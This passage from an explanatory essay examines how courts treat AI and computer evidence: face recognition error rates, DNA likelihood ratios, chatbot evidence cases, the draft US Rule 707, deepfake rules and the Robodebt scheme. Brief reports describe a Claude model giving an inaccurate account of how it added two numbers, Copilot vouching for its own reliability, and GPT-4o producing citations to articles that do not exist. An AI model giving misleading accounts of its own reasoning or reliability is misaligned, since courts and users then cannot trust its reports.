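The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, whose members include judges, lawyers and the Director of Public Prosecutions, considered the matter on 1 May 2026. David Ormerod attended as a guest. He had objected to repealing section 69, but the Law Commission rejected his objection in 1997. According to the minutes, *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026), members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish, in every case with computer output, that the computer had worked correctly.

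That is a good reason not to restore section 69 as it stood. The objection does not apply to Amendment 21, which required no proof for undisputed evidence, or to the staged scheme, which requires proof only when the records are missing or raise a concern.

The committee approved draft amendments to the rules, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debates. The minutes do not include the wording. The *1 May 2026 agenda* places the amendments in Part 20, which deals with hearsay, and says they are meant to "encourage compliance with existing statutory conditions for admissibility". Those conditions are in sections 117 and 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, which concern information that people supply.

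Better compliance with section 129 could be useful. In Daniel's case, the section might require the prosecutor to prove that the custody photograph filed under his name shows him. A clerk's filing error could otherwise make a correct match point to the wrong man. But once the prosecutor had proved that the photograph showed Daniel, the section would not help the court decide whether he was the burglar. The breath-test machine takes its measurement directly from the driver, so there is little human input to verify. In the Horizon cases, the prosecutor might have had to prove that branch staff had entered their transactions correctly. A deposit that staff entered once but the system recorded twice would still have met that requirement.

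The committee's powers are also limited. It has agreed that its rules cannot determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because the common law decides that (*Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026)). The presumption about computers is also common law, so procedure rules probably could not abolish it. They might still help considerably, for instance by requiring prosecutors to identify the computer evidence that a case depends on and to say early on what error records exist.

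The committee signed its next set of amendments at that meeting, and the minutes contain nothing about computer evidence. The *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made on 29 June and mostly in force from 5 October, amend Parts 18 and 24 but none of the Parts between them, including Part 20. The committee scheduled further meetings for 24 July and 2 October. In September 2026, seventeen months after the call for evidence closed, the government's page for it still showed no response.

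Neither the new Act nor the June rules changed the presumption. If a court applied the presumption to Daniel's match, he would still have to find some evidence that the software was unreliable before the prosecutor had to defend it.

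## Why an AI system can work as designed and still be wrong

If face recognition software picks out Daniel because the burglar's photograph is not in the database, it has made a mistaken inference, which is a false conclusion that a system reaches while working as designed. A malfunction is a departure from the design, as when a system records one deposit twice. Engineers can repair a malfunction once they find it, but if a trained model is right 99 times in 100, there may be nothing to repair when it is wrong. PROBabLE Futures argues that people may be able to understand such systems only through their statistical accuracy. Asking whether the computer was operating properly is therefore a better test for Horizon's errors than for Daniel's match.

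### Errors without a fault

A statistical method can have an error built into it. To estimate how rare a DNA profile is, a program uses a table of how common each genetic marker is in a particular population. Roth gives the example of a black defendant who has lived in Northern Ireland for many years, for whom the British Afro-Caribbean table might be more suitable than the FBI's African-American one. With the wrong table, the program would misstate the odds of a chance match even if it did every calculation correctly.

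A model can also receive inputs unlike the examples it was trained on. Software trained on sharp, front-facing photographs may do worse with a grainy still taken from above. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Singh and Devi, 2026) cites an experiment on degraded images by Maria Cuellar and colleagues, in which leading face recognition programs misidentified people with darker skin more often than people with lighter skin.

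Someone must also decide how strong a signal has to be before the system acts on it. According to Roth, one of Tesla's theories about a fatal crash was that the car's radar had detected a truck's trailer but the software had discounted it. The designers had wanted to stop the car from braking for harmless structures. A setting that prevents one kind of error often causes more of another. With face recognition, the police choose the setting themselves.

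Chatbots usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce different figures, as a New York judge found when he tested this.

Suppliers also change their systems. British police search the Police National Database with face recognition software whose algorithm changed in 2021. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that Home Office tests in 2022 found a sevenfold increase in correct matches. This improvement made any earlier test out of date. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change the model without its users noticing, so an expert who repeats a question a year later may be testing a different system.

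Asking an AI system to explain its output may not reveal how it produced that output. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the steps inside one of the company's Claude models as it added 36 and 59. The model estimated the sum, separately worked out the last digit, and combined the two to get the correct answer, 95. When the researchers asked how it had reached that answer, it described the standard school method of carrying the one, which was a plausible explanation but not the method it had used.

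### Face recognition

The best facial recognition programs are very accurate on good photographs. In a test by the US standards agency NIST in early 2025, a program from the Japanese company NEC searched 12 million mugshots and missed the right person in 0.07% of searches where that person was in the database, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score* explains that NIST compares programs at a setting where 3 in 1,000 searches for an absent person produce a false match. At that setting, NEC's program was about four times as likely to produce a false match when the person was absent as to miss the person when they were present.

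These scores do not apply directly to police work. NIST (2020) described the programs it tested as prototypes from suppliers' laboratories, and its test images as mugshots, profile views and webcam photos, none of which is much like a still from a security camera.

The most relevant British test is the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which examined Cognitec's program for searching the Police National Database. The laboratory took photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from acting agencies, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs. With no threshold for how similar two faces must be before the program reports a match, it ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But it then also returns somebody even when the person searched for is not among the photographs, so the laboratory tried several thresholds.

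| Threshold | Searches that missed a person who was in the database | Searches that gave a false match for a person who was not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |

The software works equally well in every row. Only the user's setting changes, and this raises the false match rate from zero to nearly a third. The rate also differs greatly between groups, which the averages don't show. At a threshold of 0.80, searches for a Black woman who was not in the database gave a false match 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a white woman. Most false matches are to people in the same group as the person in the image, so Black women whose photographs are in the database bear most of that risk.

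Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold. Wilding and Boffey report that the share of searches producing a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month. On the laboratory's photographs, even the strictest setting in the table misses fewer than one true match in ten. If most of the lost leads were false, a match at the old setting was weak evidence. If most were true, police images must score far lower than the laboratory's photographs, and the laboratory's error rates are a poor guide to police searches.

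The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the journalists which threshold is now in use. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that the operational setting finds over 99% of true matches. In the laboratory's results, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where at least 2.7% of searches for someone who is not in the database return a false match.

The real database is also about a hundred times larger, with some 19 million photographs, and each photograph is another chance to find a lookalike. If every photograph had the same small, independent chance of causing a false match, a threshold that produced false matches in 0.2% of the laboratory's searches would produce them in about 19% of searches of the full database. Real photographs don't meet that assumption, so this is only a rough indication of how much database size can matter.

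Under the Home Office's rules, a facial recognition match is intelligence, not evidence. A trained operator and an investigating officer must each compare the images, and the police must look for other evidence before acting. These safeguards did not protect Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer from Southampton. Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software* reports that police arrested him on 8 January 2026 for a burglary 100 miles away. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that he had never visited the city where the burglary took place and that police held him for almost ten hours. The software had confused him with another man of South Asian heritage.

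Thames Valley Police later wrote to Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". According to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*, the force denied racial profiling on the grounds that officers had assessed the images themselves. That assessment was a weak check because the software had selected Choudhury's photograph from millions for its resemblance to the suspect, so an officer who compared the two was bound to see a resemblance. Choudhury is now claiming damages.

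CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio's wrongful-arrest suit to proceed, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Vizcay Osorio alleges that a detective identified him as a cheque fraudster from a face match alone. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. The judge ruled that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". An error rate cannot be calculated from known cases, because nobody counts the people whom police question and release.

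### DNA mixtures

Swabs from crime scenes often contain DNA from several people. Suppose police find a mixture from two people on the window latch the burglar forced. A program compares two explanations, that the DNA came from Daniel and an unknown person, or that it came from two unknown people. It reports a likelihood ratio:

*LR* = (probability of this mixture if Daniel contributed) / (probability of this mixture if he did not)

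If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.0000005, the ratio is one million. An expert can then say that the mixture is a million times more probable if Daniel contributed. That does not make it a million times more likely than not that he contributed, because the odds also depend on the other evidence:

odds after the DNA result = odds before it × *LR*

Suppose that, before the test, Daniel was no more likely than any of 100,000 local men to have left the DNA. His odds were about 1 to 100,000, and a likelihood ratio of 1 million raises them to 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. If the correct ratio was only 10,000, the probability is 9%. Even a correct ratio would not show when he touched the latch. The ratio would also be much lower if the alternative source were his brother, who shares much of his DNA.

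The program's designers must make several judgments before it can calculate a ratio. One that Roth mentions is the level at which a faint signal counts as a genetic marker instead of noise. They must also estimate how often a contributor's markers fail to appear and how often contamination adds others. Experts can reasonably disagree about these choices, and checking the code will not show which is right.

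Ordinary bugs occur too. In Queensland, Australia, a coding mistake in DNA software affected the reported statistics in several cases, though generally by no more than a factor of ten. In Daniel's case, a tenfold overstatement would mean the true probability was about 50% instead of 91%.

A laboratory can validate such a program by mixing DNA from known people and checking whether the program includes the contributors and excludes everyone else. Testing the size of the ratio is harder, because nobody knows the true figure for a given mixture. Roth warns that a program that rarely includes the wrong person might still report ratios that are wrong by orders of magnitude.

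Testing known non-contributors provides a partial check on a program's likelihood ratios. Averaged over all the results a non-contributor could produce, a correctly calculated ratio cannot exceed 1, so at most one non-contributor in a million should get a ratio of a million or more. If such ratios occur more often, the program is overstating the evidence. By the 3/*n* rule, testers would need about three million comparisons without such a result to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a million. A laboratory can simulate that many people on a computer but cannot prepare that many physical mixtures.

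The conditions of a validation test matter as much as the number of comparisons. Roth points out that developers often validate DNA analysis programs under ideal conditions, while investigators use them on degraded or complicated samples that human analysts cannot interpret. Accurate results with plentiful DNA from two people are therefore little evidence that a program will be accurate on a trace sample from four.

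### General chatbots

*In re Weber* (2024) was a dispute over a family trust in New York. The trustee had kept a holiday property in the Bahamas, and the beneficiary argued that she should have sold it and invested the money. His expert, Charles Ranson, estimated the loss and cross-checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose chatbot. Ranson could not remember what he had asked it and did not know what sources it had used or how it worked.

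The judge asked Copilot what $250,000 invested in a particular fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. Copilot gave $949,070.97 on one court computer, $948,209.63 on a second, and slightly more than $951,000 on a third. The judge accepted that the differences were not large, but thought any variation called the chatbot's reliability into question.

The three answers differed by only about 0.3%, which might not matter in a rough estimate of damages, and identical answers would not have shown that the figure was right. A more serious problem was that nobody had shown how accurate Copilot was at such calculations. Ranson had also made mistakes that perfect arithmetic would not have corrected. His calculation began from a date more than three years before the trust owned the property, and his later report left out the proceeds of its sale in 2022.

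The judge also asked Copilot whether it was reliable. Its reply was "you bet", but it included a recommendation that experts verify its figures before anyone used them in court. The judge concluded from this that "even Copilot itself self-checks". He was right that its developers saw a need for human supervision, but a chatbot can produce a sentence about checking its figures without having checked them.

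New York's highest court had accepted a DNA-mixture program in *People v Wakefield* (2022), after experts explained its formulas and published studies. The judge in *Weber* had no comparable evidence about Copilot. He had already found Ranson's opinion unreliable on other grounds, so the outcome did not depend on the chatbot.

Copilot's answers in 2024 are a poor guide to current chatbots, which often write and run a short program for a calculation like this. Doing so removes much of the variation in the arithmetic, but they can still start from the wrong date or use the wrong data.

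In *Kohls v Ellison* (2025), a federal judge in Minnesota excluded an expert's declaration about deepfakes because it cited academic articles that did not exist. The expert had used OpenAI's GPT-4o while drafting it. The chatbot could have been working as designed, since a model that produces likely sequences of words can produce a plausible reference to an article that does not exist.

Some courts have issued general guidance on chatbots. PROBabLE Futures quotes the Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia, as telling litigants that a generative AI system's output is "not presumed to be correct". New South Wales goes further and bars people from using such systems to write witness statements.

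### Roth's theory of machine testimony

Roth argues that courts should treat many machine outputs as a kind of testimony. Jurors can examine a bloodstained knife for themselves, but they cannot tell whether to believe a match score just by looking at it. In that respect the score is like a witness's statement, whether or not a machine can think or intend to lie.

She compares the usual weaknesses of human witnesses with what she calls "black box dangers". A machine can give false information by design, as when Volkswagen engineers programmed diesel cars to report misleading emissions during tests. Its output can also be ambiguous. Jurors can misread a program's "most likely", just as they might take a witness's "damn sure" to mean 99% sure when the witness means 80%. A machine can also analyse its data wrongly because of a bug, a bad assumption or a misleading pattern in its training data.

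Cross-examination does little to expose these dangers. Roth rejects the idea that a machine's output is its programmer's statement, because the programmer did not witness the event and often cannot predict what the program will do. An expert who reads out the result may know no more about how the machine reached it, and questioning that expert can create "a veneer of scrutiny". Roth makes a similar complaint about absent human speakers and information from animals in a later essay, *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*.

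She proposes testing systems before anyone uses them, rather than excluding machine evidence in general. She would also let the parties try different inputs before trial, much as a lawyer puts hypothetical questions to an expert. Challengers could also point to inconsistent outputs, as the judge in *Weber* did with his three computers. Daniel's lawyers could ask the police to remove his photograph and repeat the search. If another man scores almost as high, the match barely distinguishes Daniel from other people. They could also try a different frame from the same footage and see whether Daniel still comes first.

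Roth also suggests that judges could warn juries about certain machines, or require corroboration, as some American states do for an accomplice's testimony. The corroboration would have to be independent of the match. If police put Daniel in an identity parade because the software picked him, a witness might pick him because of the same resemblance that caused the false match.

### When a model would deserve a favourable default

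Roth accepts that machine evidence has, on the whole, made fact-finding more accurate and objective. That is one reason to trust a good model. Another is that testers can measure its errors on thousands of known cases, whereas courts hear eyewitnesses without knowing how often they are wrong, so it would be odd to distrust a model because its error rate is known. No officer could search 180,000 photographs and find the right one in 3,510 of 3,513 attempts.

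This is a good argument for letting courts hear such evidence, but presuming the evidence reliable requires a stronger one. The law does not presume that an eyewitness is right, and a defendant can question her about the light, the distance and her eyesight. A model's mistakes can also recur in every case where the same conditions arise. Roth warns in *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* that such tools can look more reliable than they are because they appear objective.

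For a default to be fair to Daniel, validation would have to show several things:

- Testers used cases like his, with security camera stills of similar quality and a database of similar size.
- They measured false matches as well as missed ones, at the threshold the police used and separately for groups whose error rates differ.
- They tested the version that produced his match, and the police recorded that version and its settings.
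- They ran enough searches to support the claimed rate.
- If the prosecution relies on the officers' review of the match, testers measured how often officers reject a false one.

The National Physical Laboratory's test meets some of these conditions. It was independent of the supplier, measured both kinds of error and reported them by group. But most of its photographs were of good quality, its database was small and it did not test the officers' review. At the strictest threshold, it found no false matches in 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database. By the 3/*n* rule, that result rules out false match rates above about 1 in 1,300 for that database, and even this limit is optimistic because the searches involved only 401 people.

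Test results also have to reach the people who need them. In the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the data regulator about the bias earlier. The Home Office has since chosen a program from another company, IDEMIA, for a new national service. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its program had top results in NIST's latest test. Neither that score nor the laboratory's results for Cognitec would show how accurate the new program is in police searches.

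This kind of validation is impossible for some models. PROBabLE Futures gives the example of tools that claim to measure emotional states, where there may be no objective way to check the answer. Such a tool should not be presumed reliable, however consistently it runs.

If a face recognition test met the conditions, a court could reasonably presume that its error rates applied to Daniel's search unless he gave a reason for doubt. The court still could not presume the match was right, because that also depends on how often the culprit is in the database. At the laboratory's rates for a threshold of 0.80, about 3% of matches would be false if the culprit were in the database in half of all searches, and about 20% if he were in it in one search in ten.

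## Reliability tests for AI evidence in American courts

American federal courts require a party that offers an expert's opinion to prove that the expert used a reliable method. If the party offers a machine-generated conclusion and calls no expert, this requirement may not apply. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the Federal Rules of Evidence, has spent three years considering whether to close this gap. It published a draft Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. In May 2026 it rewrote the draft and decided to study it further before recommending anything.

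### Authentic or reliable

Rule 901 requires a party offering an exhibit in a federal trial to authenticate it by producing enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the exhibit is what the party says it is. For a machine's output, Rule 901(b)(9) lets the party do this by describing the system and showing that it "produces an accurate result". Under Rule 902(13), in force since 2017, a qualified person can certify this in writing instead of testifying in court.

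An expert's opinion must also satisfy Rule 702. The proponent has to persuade the judge that four things are more likely than not:

- The expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury.
- The opinion rests on sufficient facts or data.
- It is the product of reliable principles and methods.
- It reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the facts of the case.

Rules 901 and 702 set different standards of proof. If a judge thinks a program is probably unreliable but accepts that a reasonable jury could find it reliable, the program's output would pass Rule 901, but expert testimony that relied on the program would fail Rule 702.

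Rule 702 governs witnesses, and a program is not a witness. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) that a party could therefore present a face recognition match through someone who merely "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works. A party could also submit the output with a Rule 902(13) certificate and no witness. The other side may still object that the output is unreliable, but no rule clearly requires the proponent to meet Rule 702's four conditions.

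At the committee's May 2026 meeting, Andrea Roth and Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, discussed Cellebrite, a tool that extracts data from phones. Owens accepted that a plain copy of a phone may not need an expert. But software that then analyses the data to infer who knows whom is doing an expert's work. Roth told the committee that a judge can currently admit such a conclusion through an ordinary witness without Rule 702 scrutiny.

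### How courts have used Rule 901(b)(9)

Rule 901(b)(9) mentions accuracy, but federal courts seem to use it rarely. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the Texas Law Review's online edition, reports that a search of opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 found only 19 that dealt with authentication under the rule.

The proponent relied on Rule 901(b)(9) in only two of the 19 cases. In the other 17, the judge usually named the rule as a suitable method, or the opposing party complained that the proponent should have used it. Courts still found the evidence admissible, or potentially admissible, in ten of those 17. The rule's accuracy requirement is easy to avoid because a proponent can often call a witness who knows the device instead, which requires no evidence that the device is accurate.

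Some judges have required evidence that the system behind the data was accurate. A court in Mississippi held that certificates could not authenticate data about a UPS truck's movements because they did not address the system's accuracy. A Louisiana court, dealing with pictures of a roof, followed an earlier appeal ruling that the proponent would have to establish Google Earth's "reliability and accuracy", which takes more than showing that the pictures came from Google Earth.

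Edward Imwinkelried, a law professor, wants to repeal Rule 901(b)(9) because he thinks courts should not judge a system's reliability by the low standard for authenticity. Daniel Capra, the professor who drafts rules for the committee, agrees that the provision is misplaced but worries about losing it for simple devices such as electric scales. None of the 19 cases concerned a device that simple, and nearly all involved computers, phones, satellite positioning or similar technology. This is weak evidence that scales do not need the rule, because few disputes about a weight would reach a written judgment.

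### Rule 707 as published

*AI in the Courtroom*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, gives a video reconstruction made entirely by AI as an example of the evidence at issue in the August 2025 draft. Suppose a van hits a cyclist on a street with a 30 mph limit, and she sues the driver. Her lawyer's assistant uploads doorbell camera footage to an AI program, which produces an animation of the accident and gives the van's speed as 34 mph. The lawyer offers the animation and the speed figure as evidence through the testimony of the assistant, who knows only which file she uploaded.

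The draft applied to "machine-generated evidence" offered "without an expert witness". The animation and the speed estimate fit that description, and having the assistant testify would not change that because she is not an expert. The evidence also had to be of a kind that "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a witness". A person who calculated the van's speed from the footage would be giving an expert opinion, so the draft would apply to the program's estimate. It would not apply to the original footage, which contains no opinion.

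The lawyer would then have to meet Rule 702's four conditions. The estimate would help the jury if the parties disagree about the speed. The other three conditions are harder:

- **Sufficient data.** The footage must show enough of the van's path, and the program needs the true distance between two fixed points in the picture.
- **Reliable methods.** Tests on vehicles of known speed would show how far out the program's estimates tend to be. If they are never more than 3 mph out, the van was speeding. If they can be 6 mph out, it may not have been.
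- **Reliable application.** Suppose that the van covered 66 feet in 40 frames. If the camera recorded 30 frames a second, the van took 1.33 seconds, which gives a speed of about 34 mph. If the camera recorded 25, the van took 1.6 seconds and was travelling at about 28 mph. A program that assumed the wrong frame rate would report a lawful driver as speeding, even if it had done well in every test.

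The assistant could not answer questions about any of this. The lawyer would need validation studies and probably an expert. Under the existing rules, a certificate from the software company might be enough to put the animation in front of the jury.

The draft's second sentence exempted "simple scientific instruments" without defining the term. Electric scales would presumably qualify. A breath-testing machine is a harder case because it is familiar to every court but depends on software and a disputed conversion ratio.

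### Objections to the draft

The committee held two public hearings and received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad because it could include faxes, emails and copies of phones. Elizabeth Shapiro, the Justice Department's representative on the committee, was concerned about the many widely used technologies that combine AI with other software. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, Roth suggested "computer-generated conclusions" as a more precise term.

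Roth's term avoids the need to define AI. A DNA program's likelihood ratio is clearly a conclusion, although lawyers could argue about whether a program that follows fixed formulas counts as AI. An email or a copy of a phone's data is not a conclusion. Some cases would remain difficult. For example, a dot on a satellite map is calculated, but most people would think of it as a reading.

Shapiro said that the Justice Department would rather have no Rule 707, since judges can already demand an expert under their general power to manage trials. The American Bar Association also called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). But judges can choose not to use that power, so it does not help a challenger whose judge sees no reason to doubt the software. It also gives the proponent no advance notice of what to prove.

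The Justice Department also considered the rule premature. In testimony published for a January hearing (U.S. Courts, 2026), one witness reported searching the case law and finding no example of anyone trying to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. The search excluded other kinds of AI, such as face recognition, and could find only disputes that had reached a searchable opinion. Computer records come before American courts constantly, yet Rule 901(b)(9) produced only 19 opinions in more than six years. Owens said that federal defenders were already seeing AI conclusions offered without experts, and the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association agreed that the problem already existed, especially in criminal cases.

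Other critics thought the draft would make matters worse by showing lawyers how to do without an expert. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a law firm and policy centre that promotes free enterprise, applauded the rule's goals but predicted that its text would encourage unreliable evidence. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this". She is right about the law, since the draft would have added conditions to a practice that no rule forbids. But a lawyer who had never considered offering a program's opinion through an assistant might have read the rule as permission to try. The committee could keep the rule and answer that objection by requiring an expert.

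The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* records that the College endorsed the draft because parties might otherwise use AI to avoid the safeguards that apply to human experts. Some people wanted a test for AI independent of Rule 702. Capra answered that an expert who relied on AI would then have to satisfy two tests for the same opinion.

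### The revised text

Capra prepared three versions for the May meeting. One required an expert to prove reliability to the judge, and another also required an expert to testify at the trial. Members preferred the third, which normally requires an expert but allows exceptions. Its main provisions are:

- It covers "a product of artificial intelligence" offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would apply to the same evidence from a witness. The proponent must meet the same four conditions as before.
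- The proponent must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In "exceptional circumstances" the judge can accept other proof.
- The proponent must give the other side reasonable notice.
- The rule does not apply to facts that a court can take judicial notice of, meaning facts it can accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them. Capra's example was a distance on Google Maps.
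- AI means a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set.

The rule no longer exempts simple instruments, because its narrower subject makes the exemption unnecessary. The new definition is difficult to apply to estimates of past events, such as how fast a van was going last March, because these are not predictions in the everyday sense. The committee's explanatory note says that AI draws "inferences from existing data", which fits such estimates better, but the rule itself does not include those words.

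According to Furman, the note would have judges ask whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it. They would also consider whether the challenger has had enough information about how the system works. If nobody can explain how it reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the evidence, unless the proponent can show through an expert that the system has a low error rate. The exception is sensible because validation can be better evidence of accuracy than an explanation.

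The revised rule would not always give the challenger an expert to question in front of the jury. Roth thought a written statement to the judge might be enough to "provide" an expert. The cyclist's lawyer could then satisfy the judge on paper and play the animation to the jury with only the assistant testifying. The note acknowledges this concern and recommends that judges consider telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

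### Deepfakes and the autumn meeting

The committee planned to discuss Rule 707 in the autumn together with a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes, which are fake recordings, images or documents made with generative AI. Under the deepfake draft, the challenger must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the item is fake. If the challenger does so, the proponent must prove that the item is more likely than not authentic. This resembles the English presumption about computers and has a similar justification, because proving that every undisputed video is real would waste a lot of time.

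It has a similar weakness. Shapiro asked how a challenger could produce such evidence if deepfakes are undetectable. Capra suggested that the device a file came from, or its place among genuine files, might reveal a fake. Furman thought a defendant might need only a sworn statement that he was not the person in the video. The Law Commission expected similar leniency from English judges, but many of the defendants the Post Office prosecuted could not rely on such leniency.

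Deepfake disputes are still rare in federal courts. In a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research body, 15 of the 931 judges who responded had dealt with one. Of the rest, 82% said they would want some initial evidence before considering a claim of fabrication.

According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether either rule was needed and, if so, how to make it workable for litigants and companies. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported on 16 October that OpenAI and Meta had warned that deepfakes could cause difficulties for courts. If the companies that build these systems cannot identify their output, a defendant probably cannot either.

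Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" their AI project. The obstacles it reports include the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rule-making and the difficulty of defining AI. Even if the committee continues, it must publish the revised Rule 707 for comment again, and the rule could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest, according to the Texas Law Review essay.

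### State courts

State courts have their own evidence rules, often modelled on the federal ones, and some states have acted without waiting for federal changes. In January 2025 the Utah Supreme Court Advisory Committee on the Rules of Evidence (2025) listed as "in draft" a Rule 707 and a Rule 901, which have the same numbers as the federal proposals. Louisiana passed a law that year requiring lawyers to use reasonable diligence to check that evidence is authentic before they offer it. That check may catch a deepfake, but a lawyer could comply with the law and still offer an authentic printout of a wrong estimate.

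Judges have also acted without new rules. The New York judge in *Weber*, who tried Copilot on three court computers, held that lawyers must disclose when evidence comes from AI and that, before admitting it, a court should hold a hearing on whether specialists generally accept the method. His trial-level decision does not bind other judges. In *Washington v Puloka* (2024), a murder case near Seattle, a judge applied the same general acceptance test and excluded a phone video that the defence had enhanced with AI.

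A New York appeal court has excluded a video, ruling that it was a deepfake and that its proponent had not properly authenticated it. The dissent objected that the decision would make proponents prove in every case that their evidence was not fake. Draft Rule 901(c) would avoid that result by requiring the challenger to first produce some evidence of fakery.

### Which side has to produce the evidence

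Under the revised draft of Rule 707, the prosecutor would have to give notice of Daniel's face match and would normally need an expert to show that the software was reliable on footage like that of the burglar. If nobody had tested it on grainy stills, the jury would probably not hear about the match. If an English court applied the presumption of reliability, the same lack of testing would hurt Daniel, because he would have no results to cite as a reason for doubt.

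The American approach is fairer in that case, because the police and their supplier are much better placed than Daniel to test the software or obtain test results. It is less obviously fair when a defendant offers the AI evidence. A reliability test can keep out material that the defence wants the jury to see, as in *Puloka*, and a defendant with little money may be unable to pay for the expert that Rule 707 would normally require.

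The rule's protection would depend on how judges applied it. The committee amended Rule 702 in 2023 partly because many courts had been treating its conditions as questions of weight for the jury, instead of requiring the proponent to prove them before the evidence was admitted. In England, the House of Lords similarly made section 69 much weaker when it allowed a witness with no technical expertise to testify that a computer was working properly.

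Changing "machine-generated evidence" to "artificial intelligence" also excludes ordinary accounting software, so the revised Rule 707 would probably not have applied to the shortfalls Horizon reported. An American prosecutor could have tried to authenticate them under Rule 901, and one of Fujitsu's standard witness statements might well have been enough. Roth's phrase "computer-generated conclusions" could have covered a Horizon shortfall, although a prosecutor would no doubt have argued that it was only bookkeeping.

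## Officials who defer to automated decisions

A benefits office can develop an institutional presumption of reliability through the way it organises its staff's work.

Suppose an official receives 60 fraud alerts in an eight-hour day. She has eight minutes for each, but a proper check of the claimant's records takes forty. Each alert opens a case, so she starts from an accusation and looks for a reason to drop it. If the claimant does not answer a letter, she must treat the alert as correct. She can accept an alert with one click, but to reject it she must give a written reason, which her manager may question. Nobody has told her to presume that the alerts are right, but she will seldom find one that is wrong. Her managers may then take the low number of rejections as proof that the alerts are accurate.

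Benefit systems in Australia, Michigan and the UK have worked in much this way.

### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, an Australian government scheme known as Robodebt claimed back benefits that people had supposedly been overpaid. The correct benefit depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The scheme instead took a person's income over a longer period, usually from tax records, and assumed they had earned it evenly.

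Suppose a student earns A$1,300 a fortnight for 10 fortnights, then stops work and claims benefits for the other 16 fortnights of the year. Her annual income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$300 a fortnight (an invented rule), averaging makes it look as if she was overpaid by A$100 in each of the 16 fortnights. She gets a bill for A$1,600 that she does not owe. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the public inquiry, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially likely to have uneven earnings because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

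Under Robodebt, welfare recipients had to disprove their alleged debts. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes recipients trying to obtain payslips and bank statements from years earlier, although the department had the power to demand these documents itself. Because the debt stood if they found nothing, recipients in effect carried a legal burden, not just an evidential one.

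Robodebt raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. In 2020 the government reduced every debt that relied wholly or partly on income averaging to zero. Some of these people may have been overpaid, so this does not mean the error rate was 100%, but averaging could not identify which ones.

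Anyone with irregular work could see the fault in Robodebt's income averaging. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme was attracting heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government continued it for almost three more years and stopped it after a Federal Court case. A later Australian Government's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, blames ministers of the rival party for ignoring warnings from victims, public servants and lawyers. That government had a political interest in blaming them, but the commission's preface, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, calls income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology".

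### Michigan's fraud findings

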